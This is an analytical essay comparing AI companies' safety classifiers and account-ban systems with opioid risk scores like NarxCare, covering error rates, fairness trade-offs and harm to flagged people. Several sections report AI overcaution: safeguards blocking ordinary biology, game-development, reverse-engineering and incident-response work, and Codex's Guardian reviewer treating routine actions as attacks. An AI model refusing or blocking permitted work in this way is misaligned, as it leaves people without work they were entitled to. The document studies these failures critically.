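To work out how many harmless people a company flags, an outsider would need the false positive rate per account, or at least the rate per request and information about how those errors are spread across accounts. Companies mostly publish other figures.

OpenAI's precision figures for GPT-5.3-Codex came from a deliberately difficult test. The safeguards section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives no false positive rate, per request or per account. The test cases for that model included borderline examples from real use, conversations OpenAI's investigators had selected, and synthetic examples. Everyday traffic contains a smaller share of dangerous requests than such a test, which would lower precision, but it also contains fewer borderline requests, which would raise it.

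OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9 percent of harmless biology requests in a test, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5. That rate covers only the model's own refusals, and separate monitors can still block an answer the model would have given. OpenAI also acknowledges that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" and may affect valuable defensive work.

Anthropic reported a different type of figure when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it doesn't show how they are distributed among users. A rate of 5 percent could mean that every user triggers the safeguards in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 triggers them in every session. This difference matters much more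 for an account-level score than for a decision about a single request.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would produce many false positives, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In Anthropic's testing, a new version of the classifier then reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. If the new version still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, at most about 15 percent of the original biology flags were necessary.

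Anthropic also counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that kind of request. The company still intends to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because such work could help someone build a weapon. If a harmless vaccine researcher's request is blocked for this reason, the block counts as correct. Harmless people could therefore be affected even if the false positive rate were zero.

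Anthropic evidently tracks false positive rates. In the safety report that covers Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. The company also uses these rates to decide what to charge for. Customers usually pay nothing if a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything. According to an Anthropic help page, the exceptions are biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, which had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Customers can therefore be charged for a request in these categories that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

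According to The Executive Brief, Anthropic expected a safeguard against the development of rival models to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. These figures estimate how much the safeguard would affect, not how often it would be wrong. Anthropic originally designed it to work without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

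Outsiders can measure some request-level errors. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, puts harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and counts how many the classifier blocks. It includes a warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so any result may not hold later. Testing an account-level score this way would be much harder, because the tester would need many accounts with long, realistic histories, and creating them might itself look suspicious.

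Appeal statistics cannot fill the gap either, because they leave out everyone who never appealed.

### When one fault affects many accounts

The calculations above assume a steady error rate, but a software fault can suddenly raise it. If a fault suspended 1 percent of the 100 million accounts in the invented example for an afternoon, it would affect a million people, ten times as many as the system's ordinary mistakes. A false positive rate measured on a normal day would not reflect this risk.

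OpenAI had several such problems in 2026. On February 12, a programmer noticed that Codex had become slower and seemed different. The programmer posted the software's logs in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), and they showed that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. A bug had apparently caused OpenAI's systems to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, but the logs alone cannot prove that the bug caused this switch.

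Most users would not have thought to check the logs. OpenAI was still planning to add notices telling people when it had switched them to another model, according to a company message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026). The company directed affected users to an identity check to regain access. The programmer who posted the logs later reported that the switching had returned even after they passed this check.

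On June 5, OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," without explaining what the issue was or how many accounts it had affected. According to *Pulsetic's ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a log of the company's status notices, the incident lasted two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

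A company is more likely to notice a mass error than an isolated one, because hundreds of simultaneous complaints point to a fault. Engineers can then reverse all of its effects together. Someone banned by mistake on an ordinary day doesn't have other people's complaints as evidence and has to persuade a reviewer that this particular flag was wrong.

It can also be unclear whether the fault caused a particular ban. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that OpenAI had restored the other accounts but left theirs banned because they had already lost an appeal. A support representative replied that the company had banned this user a day before the mass suspension, and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. The representative dated the mass suspension to July 5, but almost certainly meant June 5. Without more information from OpenAI, no one outside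 the company can check which version is right.

Another wave of complaints began around June 24. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* (2026), a forum thread, several paying customers described sudden bans, and at least two of them had already passed OpenAI's checks for cybersecurity professionals. A company representative wrote that a team was investigating but had no timetable. OpenAI later admitted in an email to one user that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. By then, the user had lost several days of access, and the paid subscription had reverted to a free one.

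During the same week, some Codex users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. OpenAI traced some of these reports to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", and described the impact as limited. *Pulsetic's OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) dates the problem to June 26 to 29. Users in the forum thread suspected the same fault had caused the bans. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI did not confirm it, and some of the bans came two days before the notice about usage limits.

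In July, a fault in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, disrupted people's work without suspending their accounts. Codex has an automated reviewer called Guardian, which follows written instructions to check whether the tool's proposed actions are safe. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI changed those instructions on July 9, and Guardian then began to treat ordinary tasks as attacks. For example, it classified saving code to a programmer's own private online storage as data theft.

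OpenAI restored the old instructions on July 13 and blamed a "prompting regression", meaning the new wording had made the reviewer worse. A measurement of Guardian's error rate from July 8 would have been out of date the next day.

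## What the scores measure and which harmless people they single out

Opioid scores and AI monitors rely on proxies, which are easily recorded signs that often accompany danger, because pharmacy records and chat logs do not show danger directly. Some people match a proxy for innocent reasons that tend to last, such as an illness or a job, so the system is likely to flag the same harmless people repeatedly.

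### Why a patient might have many doctors

A common proxy for drug seeking is the number of doctors who prescribe to a patient. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that US pharmacies dispensed in 2008. They used a statistical model to group the buyers by how they used prescribers. The most extreme group, 0.7 percent of buyers, averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers, and McDonald and Carlson presumed these people were doctor shoppers. That is a reasonable guess for someone with 32 prescriptions, but a weaker one for a patient with six prescribers in a year, which is enough to trigger one of NarxCare's default flags.

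Researchers cannot easily check such guesses because doctor shopping has no standard definition, according to *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring*. Most studies count prescribers or pharmacies but don't measure whether the prescriptions overlapped. A cancer patient might get opioids from a surgeon, then an oncologist, then a palliative care doctor, all for good reasons. NarxCare does measure overlaps, which helps because consecutive prescriptions need not overlap, but each new doctor still adds to the prescriber count.

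WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) cites a study in which 20 percent of the patients most likely to be flagged as doctor shoppers had cancer. This doesn't mean that a fifth of cancer patients get flagged. *Prescription Monitoring Program Review Among Patients with Cancer Receiving Opioids* found that checks of the prescription database at one palliative care clinic rarely showed anything abnormal, while clinical reviews and urine tests identified far more patients with worrying behaviour. So the database can make some cancer patients look suspicious and still miss most of the misuse among them.

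NarxCare's maker told WIRED that its algorithm "focuses on rapid changes" and gives less weight to prescriptions that have been stable for a long time. That should help someone who has taken the same dose for years more than a patient just out of surgery, whose prescriptions change quickly.

A patient's record may include drugs prescribed for a pet, because pharmacies record those prescriptions under the owner's name, and dogs can need large doses of sedatives. The company says it is "very rare" for these prescriptions to raise an owner's score. Some states require an animal icon beside them, but WIRED reports that the drugs apparently still count toward the score.

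### A high risk does not show what to do

A history of taking medication for opioid addiction carries more weight than any other input in NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score. One such medication, buprenorphine, cuts the death rate from opioid addiction by half or more, according to WIRED. The weight may still be statistically sound, since people who take buprenorphine probably die of overdoses more often than patients who were never addicted. But a pharmacist who refuses them buprenorphine because of a high score makes an overdose more likely.

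The economist Angela Kilby found a more general version of this problem. Kilby trained a model to imitate the Overdose Risk Score, using insurance records of about 7 million people from 2005 to 2012. The model tried to find patients who were diagnosed with opioid addiction after an opioid prescription. Only about 23,000 people in the data had an addiction, and Kilby excluded 56 percent of them because their addiction came before their first prescription. When the model flagged everyone at or above the 99th percentile of risk, 11 percent of the flags were correct, and at the 95th percentile, fewer than 5 percent were.

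Kilby's model tended to wrongly flag people who had built up many risk factors over a lifetime but had taken opioids for years without trouble. It usually rated people low-risk if it had little data on them. Patients with long illnesses have long records, and a model like this rates people as riskier when more is recorded about them.

Kilby also told WIRED that a high score had no correlation with how much refusing a prescription would reduce a patient's chance of addiction. Even a perfect forecast of addiction might not identify the patients whom a refusal would protect, because some would become addicted with or without the next prescription. Kilby had no access to NarxCare's own data and predicted addiction rather than death, so these results are evidence about the method but do not measure the product's error rate.

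### When the labels are wrong

To train or test a score, researchers need past cases labeled by whether the danger was real. For opioid risk scores, the label is often a diagnosis of addiction. A patient gets this diagnosis only if a clinician notices the problem and records it, and some clinicians avoid recording it because of the stigma. If clinicians question and test some patients more than others, they will find more addiction among those patients, and a score trained on the diagnoses will partly reflect whom clinicians suspected.

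*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of label can matter. The classifier searched the clinical notes of patients at a Chicago hospital for signs of opioid misuse, including heroin use. The researchers compared its results with a questionnaire that staff had given to patients during 56,227 hospital stays. According to the questionnaire, 628 of these stays (1.1 percent) involved misuse. The classifier caught 98 percent of them, but only 37 percent of the stays it flagged involved misuse according to the questionnaire (its PPV).

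A reviewer then read the charts of patients for whom the classifier and the questionnaire disagreed. The classifier had flagged 1,081 patients whose questionnaires showed no misuse, and the reviewer judged that 533 of them had at least probably misused opioids. Counting these as correct flags would raise the PPV from 37 percent to roughly two thirds. Many patients had apparently not answered the questionnaire truthfully, which is understandable when the answers go into a medical record.

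The higher figure has weaknesses too. For 345 of the 533, the evidence was misuse recorded earlier in the notes. The reviewer's rules counted a patient in remission as a probable case, so someone who had stopped years ago could be reclassified from a false positive to a true positive. The reviewer also used the same notes as the classifier, so a doctor's unfair suspicion recorded there might have led both to the same error.

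AI companies usually have even less to check their scores against. Hooker and colleagues could follow Epic's patients for a year and count the overdoses, but an AI company seldom learns whether a flagged user went on to attack anyone. Experts labeled the content in OpenAI's test of its cyber monitor, so the test measured how often the monitor agreed with them.

If a banned user never attacks anyone, the company also cannot tell whether the ban stopped a crime or punished a harmless person. A successful appeal can correct a mistaken ban, but if the company used the bans that were not overturned as labels to train its next classifier, that classifier would learn the old one's mistakes.

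### The question about childhood sexual abuse

The Opioid Risk Tool treated men and women differently by design. Webster, who created the questionnaire, explains in *Another Look at the Opioid Risk Tool* that a history of sexual abuse before adolescence added 3 points for a woman and none for a man. A total of 0 to 3 meant low risk, and 4 to 7 moderate risk. A 30-year-old woman with depression and a history of such abuse therefore scored 5, or moderate risk, while a man of the same age with the same history scored 2, or low risk.

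The difference arose because Webster had found a study in which sexual abuse tripled girls' risk of addiction, but no similar study of boys, according to WIRED. Without that evidence, the form effectively treated the abuse of boys as adding no risk. Other items put men at a disadvantage. On the original form, for example, a family history of alcohol abuse counted for 3 points in a man and 1 in a woman.

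Childhood sexual abuse does appear to be a risk factor. *Impact of adverse childhood experiences on analgesia-related outcomes* includes an Australian study of 6,050 twins, in which people who had suffered such abuse developed opioid abuse or dependence at about 2.6 times the rate of others. The question can therefore be defended on the grounds that it helped clinicians watch over patients who were more likely to develop opioid problems.

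But the tool worked about as well without the abuse question. *Development of the Revised Opioid Risk Tool to Predict Opioid Use Disorder* (Cheatle, Compton and colleagues, 2019) compared chronic pain patients who became addicted after starting opioids with patients who took them long-term without becoming addicted. The tool's odds ratio (a measure of how strongly the score was linked to addiction) was 1.62 with the abuse question and 1.65 without it. The other questions, such as those about depression and past drug use, probably captured most of the same information.

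The revised version, which gives every remaining item one point, had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85 percent each and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 76 percent. The PPV could be that high only if around 35 percent of the people tested were addicted. In a clinic where 5 percent of patients were going to become addicted, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 23 percent.

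Webster now says the revised tool should replace the original. Webster meant the score to show who needed closer monitoring, but some doctors used women's answers to refuse them opioids. A copy of the original form from the insurer Humana, which cites a web page last accessed in December 2025, still gives 3 points to women and none to men.

### Differences by race

Critics often expect opioid models to exaggerate the danger posed by Black patients. Some models do, but others make the opposite mistake.

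*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (Thompson and colleagues, 2021) audited the classifier that Afshar and colleagues had tested. The classifier missed 32 percent of the Black patients who misused opioids and 17 percent of the White patients who did. The Black patients it missed also had higher predicted risks of dying or returning to hospital than the White patients it missed. Thompson and colleagues then recalibrated the classifier, adjusting how its raw results translate into risk. This removed the gap in missed cases and barely changed the other error rates.

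Being missed is a disadvantage here because the hospital wanted to find people who needed addiction treatment. If a hospital instead used the classifier to decide whom to refuse painkillers, the same error would spare some Black patients a refusal.

As critics of risk scores expect, a high score from STORM, the Veterans Health Administration's risk tool, meant less danger for a Black patient than for a White one. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023) covers 84,473 patients with opioid prescriptions and similarly high STORM scores. In the six months after scoring, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die than White patients.

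Poor record-keeping might explain some of the difference in overdoses, since hospitals record only the events they see. It is less likely to explain the difference in deaths, part of which is due to age. The agency uses the highest scores to select patients for a case review by several specialists, so an inflated score immediately leads to extra attention, which patients may or may not welcome.

A third type of model predicts whether people will stay in addiction treatment. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested four such models on US treatment records from 2015 to 2019 and found that they overestimated how likely Black patients were to drop out early. If a clinic saved its places for the patients most likely to stay, this error would lead it to turn away some Black patients, but if it used the predictions to decide who needed more support,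 those patients would get extra help.

Even the direction of a bias can depend on the label. In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2020) studied 42,525 White and Black patients with opioid addiction who were on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Only 24.1 percent of the White patients and 8.6 percent of the Black patients had received medication for their addiction. Park and colleagues imagined a health system that didn't have enough medication for everyone and gave priority to patients whom a model rated as high-risk, so a patient would want to be flagged.

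The researchers trained the model on four definitions of high risk. The model favoured White patients when the definition was based on psychiatric diagnoses or the cost of psychiatric emergencies, and Black patients when it was based on total medical costs or emergency room costs. All four definitions sound reasonable, and a developer could choose one without realising that the choice would determine which group got more of the medication. Park and colleagues recommend the definition closest to the problem being addressed, which for addiction means one based on psychiatric care.

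Researchers have tested few opioid models for fairness. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a recent review, found that such tests remain uncommon, though opioid models have had more of them than alcohol or cannabis models.

### Oliva's argument about NarxCare

Oliva argues more broadly in *Dosing Discrimination* that prescription database scores are "likely" too high for women, racial minorities, and poor or rural patients. This is a legal argument based on what the scores are thought to include. Oliva did not compare scores across groups.

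A rural patient may have to travel far to see a doctor, an uninsured patient may have to pay cash, and police arrest Black Americans more often than White Americans. If a score counts distance, cash payments or criminal records as signs of danger, it will rate these patients as riskier without anyone intending to discriminate.

It is unclear whether NarxCare uses these inputs. The company has denied using criminal records, though some states put drug convictions in the prescription databases it draws on. It told WIRED that it does not consider distance, although one of its own blog posts from 2018 suggested that it might.

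Not all of NarxCare's known inputs have the effect Oliva expects. Being male raises the Overdose Risk Score, so that input gives women lower scores than men. Doses make up half the weight of a Narx Score, and studies cited by WIRED show that doctors are more likely to deny pain medication to Black patients, which would tend to lower their scores. Oliva's expectation is better supported for patients with several serious illnesses, because they need more doctors whatever their race or sex. To settle the questions about race and sex, researchers would need patients' scores, outcomes and demographic details in one dataset.

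The company also told WIRED that it makes no adjustments for possible bias in the source data. An adjustment would be hard to get right, because a score can be fair in more than one way.

### Why one score cannot be fair in every way

Groups can differ in their base rates. In the Chicago hospital data, the questionnaire identified opioid misuse in 1.9 percent of Black patients' stays and 0.8 percent of White patients' stays. A difference like this forces a choice between two kinds of fairness. As a simplified example, suppose a system scores 10,000 people in each of two groups, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent of harmless people in both.

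| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Mistaken flags | 196 | 198 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| PPV | 45% | 29% |

Although a harmless person has the same chance of being flagged in either group, a flag is correct 45 percent of the time in group A and only 29 percent in group B. A clinician or reviewer who treats all flags alike will therefore treat flagged people in group B too harshly.

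To raise group B's PPV to 45 percent while still flagging 80 of its dangerous people, the developers would have to cut its mistaken flags from 198 to 98. A flagged person would then be equally likely to be dangerous in either group, but a harmless person in group A would be twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B.

The conflict follows from the definitions:

False positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

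If sensitivity and PPV are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate, unless the system never flags a harmless person. With any other system, the developers could make PPV and the false positive rate equal only by giving up equal sensitivity. For example, the system could catch 79 of the 200 dangerous people in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B. Both groups would then have a PPV of about 29 percent, but the system would miss most of the dangerous people in group A.

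The best measure depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a ban or a refusal of pain relief, the false positive rate matters most to harmless people, because it is their chance of being wrongly banned or denied relief. If it leads to an offer of treatment, missed cases are more serious than false positives. Park and colleagues justified a measure that ignores false positives by assuming that offering addiction treatment to the wrong patient would do little harm.

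All of this assumes the base rates are known, but they also come from labels. Some patients hide their drug use on questionnaires, and if people in one group hide it more often, the apparent difference between the groups is partly an error.

### People whose work looks like an attack

Monitors at AI companies have a similar problem with occupations, because the text of a request rarely shows whether the user has permission to do what it describes.

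A monitor may flag a user for text that someone else wrote. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called tanwe says they recruit for cybersecurity jobs and had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to sort them. The résumés described the candidates' work with phrases such as "penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and "exploit development". OpenAI banned the account for "cyber abuse" and rejected an appeal. These details come from the user, and the outcome is unknown because OpenAI moved the case to a private support ticket. If the post is accurate, the monitor failed to distinguish a description of someone's career from a request for an attack.

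People who defend systems against attacks have the same difficulty. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first tried to use Anthropic's models when it investigated an intrusion into its systems in 2026. The safeguards treated analyzing attack logs as an attack and blocked many requests, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

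Biologists who study dangerous viruses need the same facts as a would-be attacker, and a journalist investigating a scam may paste in the same messages as the scammer. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from game developers that Anthropic's coding tool blocks commissioned work on existing games over concerns about copying. Although these were refusals rather than bans, the problem is similar because code alone doesn't show whether the developer has the owner's permission.

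### The reverse-engineering bans of late 2026

Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. With software, this often involves decompiling, or turning the code a machine runs back into something people can read. The first steps can be identical whether a criminal is looking for weaknesses to exploit or an owner wants to repair a device, remove advertising or find out what data the device sends to its manufacturer.

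In the autumn of 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it much easier to reverse engineer devices by connecting AI coding agents to software for analysing them. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who installed new operating systems on their televisions and revived gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned. Some of these people then began to lose access to the AI models.

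The best-documented case is that of a security researcher known online as log4j, who used OpenAI's Codex to analyze their own 2025 Samsung television and published the analysis on October 21. Two days later, OpenAI banned the account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 in credit. The researcher insisted that they had only examined their own device and had not looked for weaknesses or built tools to exploit them.

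Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded to the growing complaints on October 26, writing that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. On November 3, 11 days after the ban, the researcher posted an email in which OpenAI apologised for "incorrectly" deactivating the account and restored access. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI did not directly mention reverse engineering in the email or say whether it had changed its policy.

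Other users had similar experiences. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) mentions someone who reported on October 12 that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried the tool. On November 2, a week after Gogineni had promised a fix, another developer received a "cyber abuse" warning for a security review of their own code. As of November 10, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had restricted by mistake.

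Koebler attributes the bans to large AI companies protecting other large companies from customers who want control over their own devices. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, told Koebler's publication, 404 Media, that every block he had seen on reverse engineering fell into the "cyber" category. He thinks AI companies set their filters too strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminals. The evidence fits Brown's explanation better, since OpenAI said the bans were for cyber abuse, said its rules allowed the work, and reversed at least one ban. The maker of Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games, shut it down because other decompilation enthusiasts objected, so its closure is not evidence of a crackdown by AI companies.

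Anthropic's users ran into blocks too, but all the reported bans involved OpenAI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, notes that neither company officially forbids reverse engineering. Anthropic still usually responds to a flagged cyber request by switching to an older model. 凤凰网 describes OpenAI as admitting its mistakes while Anthropic keeps tightening its limits. However, a weaker answer harms a user who has done nothing wrong much less than 11 days without an account, even if Anthropic blocks more requests.

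The known cases show what the users were working on, but not whether the mistakes fall more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or nationality. Hospitals record patients' race, which allowed Thompson and colleagues to compare error rates. An AI company that does not ask for such details would have to survey its users or guess from their names, and guessing would create privacy problems and add errors. A company could more easily test for differences by language, by sending its monitors the same harmless requests in several languages and dialects and counting how many they flag in each.

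## What happens to people after they are flagged

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how the clinician or company responds to it. Some clinicians who see a high NarxCare score check the patient's records, find nothing wrong and write the prescription, while others go by the score alone.

### The patient with two sick dogs

The best-known case is a psychology graduate student in Michigan, whom WIRED identifies only by her middle name, Kathryn. She had endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and she took opioids when the pain was bad. In July 2020, aged 32, she went to hospital in severe pain. Doctors admitted her to check for an ovarian cyst and said they would give her intravenous opioids until the crisis passed. On the fourth day, a staff member told her there would be no more opioids, mentioned "how high some scores are in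 your chart" and said she needed a different kind of help. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain.

About two weeks later, her gynaecologist's office wrote to say that the doctor would no longer treat her because of "a report from the NarxCare database". Kathryn's only other doctor was a psychiatrist. She took a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining such drugs with opioids raises the risk of an overdose. She also owned two rescue dogs, one with epilepsy and both with anxiety, and vets had prescribed them opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates under her name. The software had apparently misidentified her as someone getting large doses from many doctors.

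Kathryn inferred this explanation herself, and nobody has published the records that would confirm it. The letter is stronger evidence, because in it a clinic cited a NarxCare report as its reason for dropping a patient. A year later, Kathryn had no doctor except the psychiatrist and was still trying to clear her record. Her account fits what clinicians call patient abandonment, which is when a clinician ends or refuses care without arranging a safe alternative.

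WIRED also interviewed Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida who had taken the addiction medication buprenorphine for nearly a decade. In 2018, his usual pharmacy stopped stocking it, and six others turned him away. At the seventh, the pharmacist checked the database and saw a very high Overdose Risk Score, but filled the prescription anyway, reasoning that it made no sense to guard against an overdose by withholding a drug that prevents them. All seven pharmacies could presumably see the same score, so the score alone did not determine whether he got his medication. Three years later, other pharmacies were still refusing him.

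### Why clinicians refuse

Doctors have told researchers that some prescription databases take too long to open and understand. NarxCare displays its scores above the prescription history. This saves time for a doctor looking for the one worrying patient of the day, but it also lets a doctor turn someone away without reading the history.

Fear gives clinicians a reason to act on a patient's risk score. In most states, doctors and pharmacists can lose their licences if they don't check the prescription database before supplying controlled drugs. A doctor who has opened the report cannot later claim not to have seen the score. In some states, police and federal agents can search the same records, often without a warrant. Other software compares each doctor's prescribing with that of colleagues. Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital who uses NarxCare, told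 WIRED that prescribers "have gotten really scared".

The American Medical Association has complained that software which flags doctors has led to doctors immediately losing their prescribing rights, without a review by a state licensing board. KFF Health News describes Lesly Pompy, a pain and addiction specialist in Michigan who believes such software played a part in the case against him, though nobody has confirmed this. Local and federal agents raided his office in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his medical licence the following year, and in 2018 prosecutors charged him with illegally distributing opioids and with fraud. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023, but months later he was still trying to get his licence back.

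Clinicians also face much worse consequences for wrongly prescribing than for wrongly refusing. If a patient with a high score gets a prescription and then overdoses, the database shows who prescribed the drug, and the warning was on the screen. The database doesn't record that a clinician sent a patient home in pain, and if that patient then buys street drugs and dies, probably no one will connect the death with the refusal. An abandoned patient can complain or sue, but both are hard for someone who is ill, in pain and suspected of addiction.

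Stefan Kertesz, a professor of medicine at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told WIRED that this type of scoring "incentivizes the abandonment of patients who have the most serious problems", because seriously ill patients tend to see more doctors and use more pharmacies. A study that Buonora and colleagues cite gives this argument some support. It compared the Narx Scores of patients from Ohio and Indiana with their answers to a questionnaire about drug use. Falsely high scores were more likely among patients who had worse pain, and among those who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. If clinicians refuse opioids because of a high score, many of the patients they wrongly refuse will be those who most need pain relief.

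Some clinicians resist the pressure. The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024), an opinion article by the journalist who wrote the WIRED report, describes how Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon, was about to prescribe opioids after an operation when NarxCare flagged the patient as having an elevated risk. He looked more closely at the patient's history and found no reason for concern. But Mukkamala leads the American Medical Association's task force on pain and substance use, and few doctors are as well prepared to disagree with the software.

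### Clinics that turn away anyone on opioids

*Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019) measured how common refusals are by telephoning clinics in Michigan between June and October 2018. The researchers first called to find out which clinics were accepting new patients, both with private insurance and with Medicaid. On a second call, a research assistant posed as the adult child of a woman who needed a new doctor, and asked whether it mattered that the mother took opioids for pain. If the receptionist wanted details, the caller said she took two or three 5-milligram oxycodone tablets a day for back pain after an old car accident, a fairly low dose equivalent to about 15 to 23 milligrams of morphine.

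Of the 194 clinics that completed the second call, 79 (41 percent) refused to take the woman as a patient and 81 (42 percent) offered an appointment. Another 33 asked for more information. Of these, four then refused, one accepted, and 20 said the doctor would decide about opioids after a first visit. The type of insurance made no difference. The odds of accepting her were about three times as high at clinics with more than three practitioners as at clinics with only one. Lagisetty and colleagues suggest that larger clinics may find it easier to handle the extra rules, including the database checks.

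The callers spoke to receptionists, who may not have known what the doctors would have decided. They also didn't ask whether the clinic would treat the woman's other conditions if someone else prescribed the opioids. Still, real patients have to go through the same receptionists. WIRED gives a similar figure, about 43 percent, for clinics across the United States. When North Carolina's medical board asked practitioners, only 13 percent said they had stopped accepting new patients on opioids, perhaps because the states differ or because people don't like to admit to refusing patients.

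Risk scores played no part in these refusals, because the woman did not exist and had no record to check. The clinics were turning away opioid patients in general. At such clinics, a low score might even help a patient, because a nervous doctor could cite it if the prescription were questioned.

### When doctors reduce or stop opioids

Losing a prescription is most dangerous for people who have taken opioids for a long time, since their bodies have adapted to the drug. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients* (Agnoli et al., 2021) studied 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable dose, equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, for a year. Some of their doctors then tapered the dose, lowering it in steps. After a taper, patients had overdose events at 1.68 times the rate of patients whose doctors had not reduced the dose, and mental health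 crises at 2.28 times the rate. In absolute terms, the difference was about 3 to 4 more events a year for every 100 patients (Psychiatric News, 2021).

According to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021), the "overdose" category also included hospital visits for withdrawal and alcohol intoxication. Lowering a dose can cause withdrawal, so the first ratio doesn't mean 68 percent more overdoses. The risks were greater when doctors cut doses faster and when patients had started on higher doses.

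A larger study, *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose* (Oliva, Bowe and colleagues, 2020), followed 1,394,102 Veterans Health Administration patients who had an opioid prescription between 2012 and 2014. (The first author is Elizabeth Oliva, not Jennifer Oliva, who wrote *Dosing Discrimination*.) Of these patients, 2,887, or about 0.2 percent, died of an overdose or suicide. Such deaths were more likely among patients who stopped opioids, especially after long treatment.

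| Time on opioids before stopping | Risk of death from overdose or suicide, relative to not stopping |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 1.67 times |
| 31 to 90 days | 2.80 times |
| 91 to 400 days | 3.95 times |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 times |

Death rates rose immediately after patients stopped opioids and then fell over the next three to 12 months. They also rose just after patients started opioids, so starting the drug carries its own risk.

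Oliva and colleagues warn against assuming that stopping the drug caused the deaths. They counted any patient whose prescriptions ran out as having stopped, whether the doctor refused to continue, the patient felt better, or the patient's life had become unstable. Doctors may also take opioids away from the patients already in most danger. *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, a US study of 100,031 patients, found that those who had recently overdosed were tapered at 1.36 times the rate of others.

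*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by comparing 19,377 patients with their own past. Between one and two years after a taper began, patients had overdoses or withdrawal at 1.57 times their pre-taper rate, and mental health crises at 1.52 times their pre-taper rate. Lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression, cannot explain these increases, but a new crisis that led to both the taper and the later overdose could.

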